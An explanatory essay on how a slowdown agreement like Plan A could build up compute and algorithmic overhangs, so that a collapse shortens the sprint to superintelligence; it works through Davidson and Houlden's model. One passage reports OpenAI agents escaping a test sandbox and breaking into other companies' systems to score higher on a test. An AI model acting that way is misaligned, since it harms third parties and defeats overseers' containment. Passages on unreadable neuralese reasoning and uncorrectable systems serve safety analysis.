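# The risks of a compute-driven sprint to superintelligence after a slowdown agreement collapses

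## Superintelligence, AI research done by AI, and agreements to slow it

Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. No such system exists yet, but the leading AI companies are working towards one. Some researchers want governments to sign a slowdown agreement first, an international deal that limits how fast AI capabilities may advance. One version would hold AI just short of superintelligence for years while factories kept making AI chips. If the agreement then collapsed because a government withdrew or cheated, whoever controlled the accumulated chips could use them to improve AI. The final advance to superintelligence, which might have taken about a year without any agreement, could then take weeks or days. In so short a time, people may not notice that the new systems are acting against their intentions until they can no longer correct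 them or shut them down. Even if the systems did obey, the one government or company that had them could overpower everyone else.

The debate about this danger took its present form in July 2026, when the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, published *AI 2040: Plan A*. The plan proposes a verified slowdown between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* reported at the launch. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the research organisation Forethought, thinks the world will have to slow down at some point, but objects to the chips that would accumulate in the meantime. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares them to huge wooden structures that a city builds after stopping a fire at its gates. Davidson used the AI Futures Project's own estimates to calculate that the last stretch to superintelligence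 would shrink from one year to a couple of weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and to as little as a day if it broke down in 2040. These figures are model outputs and personal estimates, and nobody has signed such an agreement.

### Compute, software and the intelligence explosion

Compute is the computing power available for training, running and experimenting with AI. Researchers measure it in operations or in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. More compute gives better AI even if the methods stay the same. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the example of GPT-3, which was essentially a scaled-up GPT-2. GPT-3 could translate and write working code, while GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text. The other source of improvement is software progress, which means better algorithms,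 data and training methods with the same compute.

Much software progress consists of efficiency gains. If a new training method reaches the old result with half the operations, each chip can do the work of two. Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the efficiency of training language models doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, though the true figure could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months. That estimate leaves out gains made after the main training run, such as those from fine-tuning, and Forethought settled on six months as a rough overall figure.

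Suppose a company owns one million H100-equivalents and its software doubles in efficiency every six months. After a year, the same chips can do what four million could have done with the old software, so the company's effective compute has quadrupled without it buying any chips. If it also bought nine million more chips during the year, its effective compute would be forty times what it was at the start, because it would have ten times the hardware and software four times as efficient.

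An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast progress in which AI systems do the research that improves AI. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the phrase in 1965. Forethought's 2025 analysis considers the case in which the number of chips does not grow. Once AI can do every task in AI research, the existing chips can run several orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. These automated researchers improve the software, which makes them more capable and cheaper to run, so they can improve it further. But easy discoveries tend to come first, so each further gain takes more effort. Based on past rates of software progress, Forethought judged that the feedback is probably strong enough to outweigh this effect, in which case far more capable systems could follow within months.

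They also said the loop would be slowed because experiments need compute as well as researchers, and because training a new generation of AI can take months. Davidson accepts that a shortage of compute might prevent an intelligence explosion if the world carried on as it is. If so, an agreement that let chips accumulate and then failed would cause a fast explosion that would otherwise never have happened.

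### How much AI research AI already does

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, uses "AI R&D automation" to mean the growing delegation of research to AI systems, and "recursive self-improvement" to mean full automation with no human intervention. Its *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026 says that agents already write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

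The most detailed account from inside one company is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. In May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. A cleaner measurement comes from a test the company repeats with every model, in which Claude must make a small AI training program run as fast as possible. The average speedup rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold.

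In that test, someone else has already set the goal. Research also takes what people in the field call taste, the ability to tell which experiments are worth running. The evidence on this is more mixed. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and let them form and test their own hypotheses. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected results in about a week. The agents closed 97%, with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. But humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. The company also looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models what they would have done next. The best model of April 2026 beat the human's choice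 64% of the time. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. On this record, the models are useful for a second opinion but not yet ready to direct research.

The human share of AI research had shrunk further by the autumn. On 29 November 2026, the AI Security Institute wrote to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, with figures from the companies. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports from the letter that AI led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. According to the letter's figures for OpenAI, reported in ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), each researcher now directs nearly six eight-hour days of agent work per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year, and the agents complete without human help almost half of the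 research tasks that take several hours.

It is harder to establish whether AI itself improves faster as a result. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, reviewed the evidence and found it split as of August 2026. Anthropic's own benchmarks showed its newest models on a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent ones showed no recent speedup. ai-monitor reported that the letter to Burnham included a later estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Using internal company data, METR concluded that models were improving about twice as fast because of the automation. This is far short of an intelligence explosion, and one reason may be that speeding up one part of a process moves the bottleneck to another. At Anthropic, human review of code became the slow step once Claude was writing most of it. How long such bottlenecks will last can only be forecast. Leaders at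 OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by 2028, and a simple METR model projects that more than 99% of tasks will be automated by 2032.

### Why many proposals would slow down at this point

Many slowdown proposals would take effect when AI research is fully automated or just before, partly because automation would change what limits the pace of research. Today the limits are the supply of chips, the number of skilled people and the hours they can work. Anthropic expects that if AI did all the work, the pace would depend entirely on compute and on how quickly the systems found new efficiencies. A large stock of chips would then speed up research much more directly than it does now.

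The other main argument is that safety work takes time. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes on this in a personal capacity, argues that developers need enough time at each stage to make sure that the next generation of AI will not be catastrophic. Handing safety research to AI helps, since human specialists are few and slow, but even automated researchers need some time. Automation also weakens the check that people provide by doing the work themselves. As AI does more of the work, each generation has more influence over its successor, and Anthropic acknowledges that the rare misbehaviour of present models could compound from one generation to the next. IFP also worries about power, since a company whose internal models were far ahead of anything the public can use would gain an advantage that outsiders could barely see.

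There is also a case for halting AI development only shortly before AI can do research by itself. AI at that stage would greatly help with safety problems, medicine and the economy, and a much earlier halt would forgo that help. But if the halt ends suddenly, very little work remains before the feedback loop can start.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

A company ahead of its rivals can slow down alone and use its lead to work on safety, but only until they catch up. Carlsmith therefore looks to collective restraint, and many people inside the companies have come to a similar view. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,224 signatures at first and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

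In an open letter, employees of leading AI companies wrote that these companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask for a slowdown now. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. According to a count in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, a small minority that included many senior people.

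The timing was partly due to an accident that OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier, in which its own agents escaped from a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broke into at least two other companies' systems to score higher on a cybersecurity test. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, until then a leading advocate of acceleration, as saying on a podcast afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Experts interviewed for *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) said the companies want government-backed rules because any company that slowed down alone would risk losing ground to less careful rivals.

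Some critics found the letter too mild. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, complained that a phrase like "emerging risks" covers both escaped test models and the end of humanity, so readers can choose which it means. Others saw any groundwork for international control as a step towards tyranny.

IFP identified three claims in the letter, namely that full automation of AI research is near, that it would be dangerous, and that the option to "pace" is a good answer. It found empirical support for the first and mostly qualitative arguments for the other two, but still thought the risks serious enough to justify preparation. Its main complaint was that "pacing" could mean almost anything. Under IFP's own definition, experts would set thresholds for the kinds of automated research that pose severe risks, and a company that crossed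 one would face incentives to shift talent and compute towards safety research or towards spreading existing AI more widely. Progress could still be much faster than today's.

### Two kinds of slowdown agreement

IFP's version of pacing moves compute to other uses rather than destroying it. IFP also wants the United States to build more data centres and power supply, and cites a proposed ban on AI data centres as an example of a draconian response. The owners of a growing stock of chips could therefore turn them back to research at short notice, which is the core of Davidson's objection.

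Slowdown agreements can limit either of the two factors in effective compute, which are compute and software. Some would cap compute by limiting the construction of data centres and chip factories, and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. Davidson leans towards starting with this approach. Others, including Plan A, would hold back software while compute grows, so that capabilities rise mainly through bigger models and more chips.

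Suppose again that a company has one million H100-equivalents, and that an agreement lets its effective compute grow a hundredfold before collapsing. If the agreement capped compute, the company still has one million chips and has already made a hundredfold of software gains. If the agreement held back software instead, the company has 100 million chips and has yet to make those gains. Its AI is about equally capable in both cases when the agreement collapses, but in the second case the company has far more room for a sprint, an all-out push from near-superintelligence to superintelligence. The chips that the agreement had kept out of such a push are a compute overhang.

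Letting compute grow under an agreement also has advantages. With plenty of compute, developers can run large models that reason in text a human can read, whereas a tight budget would push them towards smaller models whose reasoning nobody can follow. Davidson considers this a big advantage. Software also leaks more easily than hardware, so an agreement that relied on software progress could help covert AI projects that breach it while it is still in force.

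### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

No slowdown agreement of either kind is in force. The most prominent current initiative is a more modest British one. On 30 November 2026 Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might be nearing a tipping point at which it could improve itself without human direction, and called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of it. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), listed four guardrails for a "Manchester Compact": people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. None of these guardrails would limit compute or the speed of progress.

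Britain wants to reach this deal during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. The institute warned Burnham in a letter of 29 November that no known method ensures that an AI model consistently acts as its developers intend. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain can lead on such guardrails but needs the United States and China on board. Those two governments already have a dialogue on AI, and IFP wants them to use it to draft guidelines for rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify compliance.

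Anthropic has said that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. That would require well-resourced companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check on the others. Someone would also have to settle in advance what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides disputes. Past arms control treaties offer some precedent, but their inspection systems took decades to build, and a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

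## How a slowdown builds up unused compute and unused algorithms

Plan A follows one imagined deal year by year from the late 2020s to 2040, which makes it useful for seeing how an overhang could build up. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the United States and China had not intervened. The AI Futures Project calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction, and estimates a 5 to 20% chance that something like it will happen.

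### What the deal forbids and what it allows

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, described the deal's terms in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The deal bans intelligence explosions but lets progress continue at roughly the pace of the past couple of decades. Companies must also publish how they train their models, including the architectures and safety techniques, and open the logs of their training data centres to everyone, but conversations with customers stay private.

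According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author wrote some of the scenario's text, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training models in licensed data centres that both countries can inspect. No model may exceed a shared capability ceiling, which the two governments raise over time, at the same time and rate. The countries in the deal, together called the Consortium, review the published research and decide which algorithms are too dangerous to use.

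In the mid-2030s the capability ceiling stops rising. By then AI is as good as a top human expert at basically every profession, a level it would have reached in 2030 without the deal. The halt limits how capable the systems are, but companies may still run more copies. Kokotajlo compares the result to a workforce that doubles once or twice a year. AI takes over desk jobs first and physical jobs once there are enough robots, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans still have paid work. The Consortium countries worry that the economy is growing too fast, so they use tradable permits for robots and compute to hold growth to about one doubling a year.

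Much of the new compute therefore does ordinary work, and part of it goes to safety. Billions of expert-level AIs study alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to share or obey human intentions, while AIs from other companies and countries monitor them. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment in a decade, but finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, thinking at a hundred times human speed, could do it in a few years. If they failed, the halt could go on indefinitely.

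A breakdown would look different depending on when it happened. In 2033, AI would still be somewhat below the level of top experts. From the mid-2030s onwards, it could do every task in AI research and would already be running in enormous numbers. After a breakdown, the chips that had been running AI accountants or AI safety researchers could run AI researchers working on capabilities instead.

### How much compute would accumulate

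In a supplement to Plan A that Forethought quotes, the world's stock of compute grows about fivefold a year (0.7 orders of magnitude) from 2030 to 2033. Growth then slows to between 26% and 100% a year (0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude) from 2034 to 2040.

By the start of 2033, three years of fast growth have increased the stock by 2.1 orders of magnitude, which Davidson rounds to a hundredfold. One more fast year and six slower ones bring the total to about four orders of magnitude, or ten-thousandfold, by the start of 2040. Davidson used 0.2 orders of magnitude for each slower year. With 0.1 the total would be about 2,500-fold, and with 0.3 about 40,000-fold, so the 2040 figure is much less certain than the 2033 figure.

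The table sets this path beside a stock that grows 2.5-fold every year from 2030, which is close to the present rate.

| Start of year | Plan A's path | Growth of 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 |
| 2033 | about 125 | about 16 |
| 2034 | about 630 | about 39 |
| 2040 | about 10,000 | about 9,500 |

Plan A assumes barely more growth over the whole decade than the present trend would give, but it assumes that most of the growth comes early. The ten-thousandfold figure is therefore less extreme than it sounds, if the present trend can last until 2040. The hundredfold figure for 2033 requires chip production to speed up a great deal.

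The present rate comes from Epoch AI's estimates of how much computing power chip companies sell each quarter. These sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy chips following the release of ChatGPT. The total stock of chips can grow faster than sales do. Suppose a chipmaker sells 10 chips in its first year, 25 in the second, 62 in the third and 156 in the fourth. Sales grow 2.5-fold every year, while the total goes from 10 to 35, 97 and 253, growing 3.5-fold, then 2.8-fold, then 2.6-fold. The real figures follow a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, and a headline of 18 November 2026 in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the latest yearly growth at 2.6-fold.

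In January 2026 the world's stock of AI compute was more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a broadly favourable review of the Plan A scenario, quotes a cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents for the United States alone in 2032, more than 300 times the world's January 2026 stock. If the world's stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would reach about 4.6 billion by the start of 2032, somewhat less than the American cap.

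These estimates have their own errors. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts compute in H100-equivalents, which measure only the peak number of 8-bit operations that a chip can perform on paper. Most of its ranges span a factor of about two, and it includes chips that companies have received but not yet installed. These errors are small compared with a hundredfold increase. More importantly, the measure understates how well newer chips do some jobs. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year when the stock of compute grew 2.6-fold. Automated researchers are agents, so the overhang might grow faster than the number of H100-equivalents.

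Growth may also be slower, because bigger computing projects take longer to plan and build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between the start of a project and the finished product. These delays would make fivefold growth a year harder to achieve. The AI Futures Project expects AI and robots to speed up the building of factories and data centres, but robots have not yet been seen to do so on that scale. If growth stayed at 2.5-fold a year, the stock in 2033 would be about 16 times that of 2030, rather than a hundred times. Kokotajlo's range in the interview covers both cases. He said that if racing resumed, the racers would have perhaps one order of magnitude more compute than they otherwise would, or even two.

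In Forethought's account of the scenario, the United States' share of the world's compute falls from about 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's rises from about 8% to 20% and that of all other countries together from about 12% to 45%. If the world total grows ten-thousandfold, American compute grows about 4,400-fold, Chinese compute 25,000-fold and the other countries' combined compute 37,500-fold. The countries with the least compute at the start would see the largest change in what they could do in a sprint.

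### Why the plan lets compute grow

The AI Futures Project knows about this problem and proposes mutually assured compute destruction, in which the chips built after the deal are destroyed if the deal fails. It still wants the chips to be built because it thinks compute helps with safety.

A safer way of building AI will often be less efficient. Kokotajlo compares this loss of efficiency, called a safety tax, to the price of seat belts and airbags. He thinks it is probably impossible to build an aligned superintelligence at the maximum possible speed. The tax can take the form of extra time, such as a longer training run, or extra compute. Suppose the safer of two methods needs ten times as much compute to reach a given level of ability. A company with a fixed number of chips cannot use it without falling behind in a race. If the number of chips grows tenfold and an agreement bans the less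 safe method, every company can switch to the safer one without losing ground to the others.

The main example is reasoning in readable text, which people or other AIs can check for signs of bad intentions. The method that uses less compute may be neuralese, the researchers' name for reasoning in long strings of numbers that only the model can interpret. Davidson thinks people will eventually have to learn to align neuralese systems.

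However, a company that breaks the agreement can escape the tax. In the example above, it could go back to the method that uses less compute and get ten times as much out of its chips without acquiring any more. Compute used for safety during the agreement is therefore also part of the overhang.

Compute is also preferable because governments can track it. Only a few companies design AI chips, only a few factories make them, and most chips sit in data centres that are hard to hide. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Algorithms leak to covert projects much more easily than chips do, and inspectors can't take back an algorithm once it is public.

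Forethought thinks developers could reduce this leakage by favouring algorithms that only work well with huge amounts of compute, or by designing software and chips for each other so that the software runs badly on anyone else's hardware. If these ideas worked, they would weaken the case for growing compute, but no one has tried them against a determined government.

In the scenario, every citizen also receives a dividend whose value rises with compute production. Astral Codex Ten puts it at $25,000 a year in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for steep falls in prices. The dollar amounts are hard to take literally, but such a payment would give voters a strong interest in more chips. The plan's supporters also don't want to pause for decades. They expect a deal to weaken over time, and a covert project with even 1.5% of the world's chips could become dangerous after ten years or more.

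### Techniques that everyone knows and nobody may use

Unused algorithms build up alongside unused compute. Under Plan A, researchers can still look for better algorithms, but they must publish what they find, and the Consortium then decides whether anyone may use it. The banned techniques form an algorithmic overhang, a stock of methods that are publicly known but that no law-abiding company has put into its models. A government or company that abandoned the deal could adopt them almost at once.

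The two overhangs multiply. Suppose a country's compute has grown a hundredfold by the time the deal fails, and the banned techniques would make training ten times as efficient. Its effective compute could then reach a thousand times its level when the deal began, with the tenfold gain from the techniques arriving as fast as engineers could write and test the code.

Some techniques also give a larger advantage when they are used with more compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. In experiments with about 10^15 operations, the transformer matched the performance of an LSTM with six times the compute. At 10^17 operations, the factor was 28. A technique like this might look modest in a small test in 2031 but be a large advance on the hardware of 2039. The Consortium would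 have trouble judging which discoveries to ban, because a small test would understate the danger and a full-size test would mean building the system it was worried about.

New techniques might appear more slowly during a slowdown, which would partly limit the buildup of unused algorithms. AI companies now race to find better algorithms because secret ones give them an advantage over competitors. If they had to publish everything, rivals could copy each discovery and the profit would disappear. The AI Futures Project counts on this to slow discovery. But researchers would still be curious, and by the 2030s vast numbers of AI systems would be able to do research, so new methods seem unlikely to stop appearing.

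The Consortium could try to keep dangerous research secret. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted penalties for researchers who pass on new ideas, for fear that someone will publish an algorithm efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware. A reply agreed that this would have benefits but warned that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* argues for openness because people could learn which methods are frightening and stop using them. A regulator does need to know about a method to ban it, but publishing the method also shows a future defector how to use it.

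Another commenter pointed out that plentiful chips make any such discovery more dangerous. If compute were scarce, the available hardware would limit what a breakthrough in algorithms could do. Under Plan A, which would have restrained AI mainly by holding back software, developers could run the new algorithms on thousands of times more compute.

### The 2023 debate about a pause

People were arguing about overhangs well before Plan A. In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. That September, Nora Belrose of the research group EleutherAI replied to such proposals in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. She argued, among other things, that a pause would make a sudden jump in capabilities more likely, because hardware and algorithms would keep improving during the ban and developers would use all the improvements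 together when it ended. Safety researchers would meanwhile have had only older models to study.

In the same year, Zach Stein-Perlman, then at the research group AI Impacts, wrote about the questions that would decide whether the overhang argument is a good one. A central question is what happens to progress once the restriction ends, and two simple models lead to very different predictions.

Suppose the largest training run would normally grow threefold every year, and a ban freezes it for three years. In the catch-up model, developers return to the old trend as soon as the ban ends, so the next training run is 27 times as large as the last. Society reaches no level of AI earlier than it would have without a ban, but it skips the steps in between and has no time to learn from them. In the other model, progress resumes at its old rate from where it stopped. The next year's run is three times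 as large, and AI stays permanently three years behind the old trend.

How quickly developers can catch up after a ban depends on what limited progress before it. They can catch up quickly if the limit was the supply of chips and chips pile up during the ban, but not if it was the time needed to learn from one generation of models before building the next. The outcome may fall in between, with a period of faster progress that never fully makes up for the delay.

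*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, questioned whether the chips would pile up. Companies spend money on chips and research because they expect to earn it back from better models. If a government forbids better models, companies have less reason to spend, and hardware and algorithms should improve more slowly. This is a good reply to the claim that any pause creates a large overhang, but it applies less to Plan A. Under that plan, companies have a strong reason to buy chips because they can sell the work of expert-level AI to the whole economy, and the participating governments want compute to grow.

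Plan A also differs from both models in that, if the deal failed, the last stretch to superintelligence could be faster than it would ever have been otherwise. In the catch-up model, the worst that can happen is a return to where AI would have been anyway. Under Plan A, the stretch could be faster because the speed of an intelligence explosion depends partly on how much compute is available when it starts. Without the deal, it would start in 2030 with the chips available then. If the deal failed in 2040, it would start with about ten thousand times as many. Superintelligence would still arrive years later than it would have without the deal.

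### Overhangs in other technologies

If restrictions commonly led to sudden jumps, the history of other technologies should contain examples. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for them in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) and concluded that there were none. This suggests that a technology held back for a time does not usually leap to where it would have been, which counts against the catch-up model as a general rule.

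Naval tonnage between the world wars is among the more relevant evidence because an arms control treaty restrained it and later collapsed. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited Britain and the United States to 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, and Japan to 315,000. It also stopped most new construction of such ships for ten years. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936. The naval powers then began building on a large scale, but battleships took years to complete. The United States laid down the battleship *North Carolina* in October 1937 and commissioned it in April 1941. Governments were also preparing for war, so it is hard to tell how much of the later growth made up for the treaty and how much would have happened anyway.

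The comparison is only partial, because the Washington treaty limited the ships themselves, and its members scrapped many of those they had. When it ended, they had to start again with steel and shipyards. A treaty that capped compute would be similar, since a country that left it would first have to build chip factories and data centres. Plan A is more like a treaty that lets every navy build and crew as many battleships as it likes, as long as they only carry cargo. Unlike a battleship, AI can also help to design its successor.

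## How extra compute shortens the last stretch to superintelligence

Anyone who broke a slowdown agreement could use the accumulated chips to train a larger model than the agreement had allowed, which would make their AI more capable in a single step. They could also use the chips to run more AI researchers and more experiments, which would speed up every later improvement.

### The jump from a larger training run

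In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate that effective compute in AI development has recently grown about tenfold a year. If each doubling keeps improving AI by the same amount, a training run with a hundred times the compute equals about two years of progress at that pace, and one with ten thousand times the compute equals about four.

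Four years of progress would probably not be enough to reach superintelligence. Davidson and Houlden very roughly estimate that AI able to automate all AI research would need another six orders of magnitude of effective compute to become a superintelligent researcher, and perhaps four more to become superintelligent at everything else. A training run 10,000 times larger would provide four of those ten orders of magnitude, and better software would have to provide the other six.

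Under Plan A, the jump would also be smaller than the total growth in compute suggests. Until the mid-2030s, companies may train bigger models as the capability ceiling rises, so they would already have used part of the new compute by the time the deal failed. New chips would stop adding to the capability of the best models only after the ceiling stops rising. Under the plan, the stock of compute grows about tenfold between 2035 and 2040, which is worth about one year of progress. The jump would be larger if a defector also used the banned algorithms in the same training run.

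### How research turns into better software

The effect on the speed of research matters more for the length of a sprint, because it lasts from the first day to the last. Davidson and Houlden's model is a good place to start, since it has few parts and each has a plain meaning. They imagine a company that replaces every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, and they ask how quickly its software improves from then on. The model has three equations:

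Rate of change of S = a · R^λ · S^(1−β)

R = (b · L)^α · (c · C)^(1−α)

L = d · S

S is the level of the company's software. It doubles when an improvement helps research as much as running twice as many AI researchers on the same chips would. R is research input. It combines L, the AI researchers' thinking (cognitive labour), with C, the compute available for experiments. The constants a, b, c and d set the starting speed.

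The Greek letters do most of the work:

- λ (lambda) describes how much is lost when more research happens at the same time. Researchers duplicate each other's work, and some steps have to wait for others. If λ were 1, doubling research input would double the pace of progress. Davidson and Houlden use 0.6, so doubling the input makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast.
- α (alpha) is the weight of thinking relative to experiments. They set it at 0.5, which gives the two equal weight.
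- β (beta) describes how much harder improvements are to find as software gets better. Their median figures imply a value of 0.25.

The last equation closes the feedback loop, because better software means more or better AI researchers. Combining the three equations gives the growth rate of software:

Growth rate of S = constant × S^(λα−β) × C^(λ(1−α))

As software improves, the AI workforce grows, which speeds up research, but easy discoveries become scarcer, which slows it down. The strength of the first effect is λα, and the strength of the second is β. Davidson and Houlden call their ratio, r = λα/β, the returns to software research. If r is greater than 1, each doubling of software takes less time than the one before and progress accelerates, while if r is less than 1, each doubling takes longer.

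With their median values, r is 0.3/0.25, or 1.2, and each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last. This mild acceleration can't continue forever, because software must eventually approach some limit on what a given amount of compute can do. They therefore let r fall with every doubling until it reaches zero at that limit. Their median guess is that progress speeds up at first, then starts slowing after a few orders of magnitude of improvement.

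The estimate of r is based partly on data. Epoch AI found that the training efficiency of computer vision systems doubled about 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled. Davidson and Houlden raised this to about 4, because better software makes AI more capable as well as cheaper and because developers also improve models after the main training run. They then lowered it to 1.2, partly because they assumed that compute stops growing and partly because they expected easy discoveries to become rarer by 2030.

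### What the model predicts when compute stays fixed

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with values drawn from wide ranges.

| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress from full automation | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
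| λα | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The estimate of the initial speed-up comes largely from surveys. Five AI researchers' direct estimates of the total speed-up imply that software progress would become 10 times as fast, while their estimates of its separate sources imply 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because less capable AI would already have made some of the easier gains.

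They estimated a chance of about 60% that the software intelligence explosion would compress at least three years of AI progress into one year, and about 20% that it would compress at least ten. The chances of compressing the same amounts into four months were about 40% and 10%. A year of progress here means what compute and software together have recently delivered in a year. Since they attribute half of that to software, three years of progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software gains. It took about three years to get from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT, and another three to get to OpenAI's o3, released in 2025.

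The results changed little when Davidson and Houlden allowed for the time it takes to train each new generation of AI. When they let AI speed up research gradually before full automation, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to about 30%, probably because that version used more favourable assumptions about r and the limits of software. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers.

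All these results assume that the company's compute does not grow after full automation. Davidson and Houlden call this assumption conservative even for an ordinary race. It also means that their figures don't directly apply to a broken agreement, where the explosion would begin with a hundred or ten thousand times as many chips.

### Adding more chips to the model

A small change to the equations gives an answer. What follows is a reconstruction, not a result from the 2025 paper. In the original, cognitive labour depends only on software (L = d · S), because the number of chips is constant. But AI researchers run on chips, so with ten times the chips a company can run ten times as many of them. Cognitive labour should therefore grow with compute as well:

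L = d · S · C

C now stands for the company's research compute as a whole, on the assumption that the share that goes to experiments stays the same. Putting the new expression into the equation for research input gives R = constant × S^α × C^α × C^(1−α). The two exponents of C add up to 1, so research input grows in direct proportion to compute. The growth rate of software becomes:

Growth rate of S = constant × S^(λα−β) × C^λ

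Multiplying compute by k makes progress k^λ times as fast, and k^λ is called the speed factor. The exponent of S doesn't change, so neither does r. Extra compute shortens every doubling of software by the same factor, but an explosion that was going to slow down will still do so, and it will slow down sooner.

With Davidson and Houlden's value of 0.6 for λ, ten times the compute makes progress about four times as fast. Having ten times as many researchers doubles the speed, and giving them ten times as much compute for experiments doubles it again.

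The AI Futures Project's estimate is somewhat higher. Forethought quotes it as estimating that each tenfold increase in compute makes the intelligence explosion about five times as fast. The reconstruction gives the same answer when λ is about 0.7, since 10^0.7 is about 5.01. That value is close to Davidson and Houlden's 0.6, so the fivefold estimate is reasonable by the standards of their model, though the project may have reached it another way.

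### From a year to two weeks or half a day

A hundredfold increase in compute is two tenfold increases, so the speed factor is 5 × 5, or 25. If the last stretch would otherwise have taken a year, it would take about 15 days. A ten-thousandfold increase is four tenfold increases, so the speed factor is 625 and a year becomes about 14 hours. Davidson rounds these to a couple of weeks and a day.

The outcome is very sensitive to λ, as the table shows for a stretch that would have taken one year.

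| λ | Speed factor for 10 times the compute | With 100 times the compute | With 10,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 58 days | 9 days |
| 0.6 | 4 | 23 days | 35 hours |
| 0.7 | 5 | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 1 | 10 | 4 days | 53 minutes |

λ is also one of the least certain numbers in the model. Davidson and Houlden say they know of no good evidence about its value. This uncertainty matters a great deal in a sprint after a long build-up, though it hardly matters in their own work, because λ has little influence on how much progress a company makes with a fixed number of chips. With α held at 0.5, their range for λα would allow values of λ from 0.3 to 1.2, which is wider than the range in the table.

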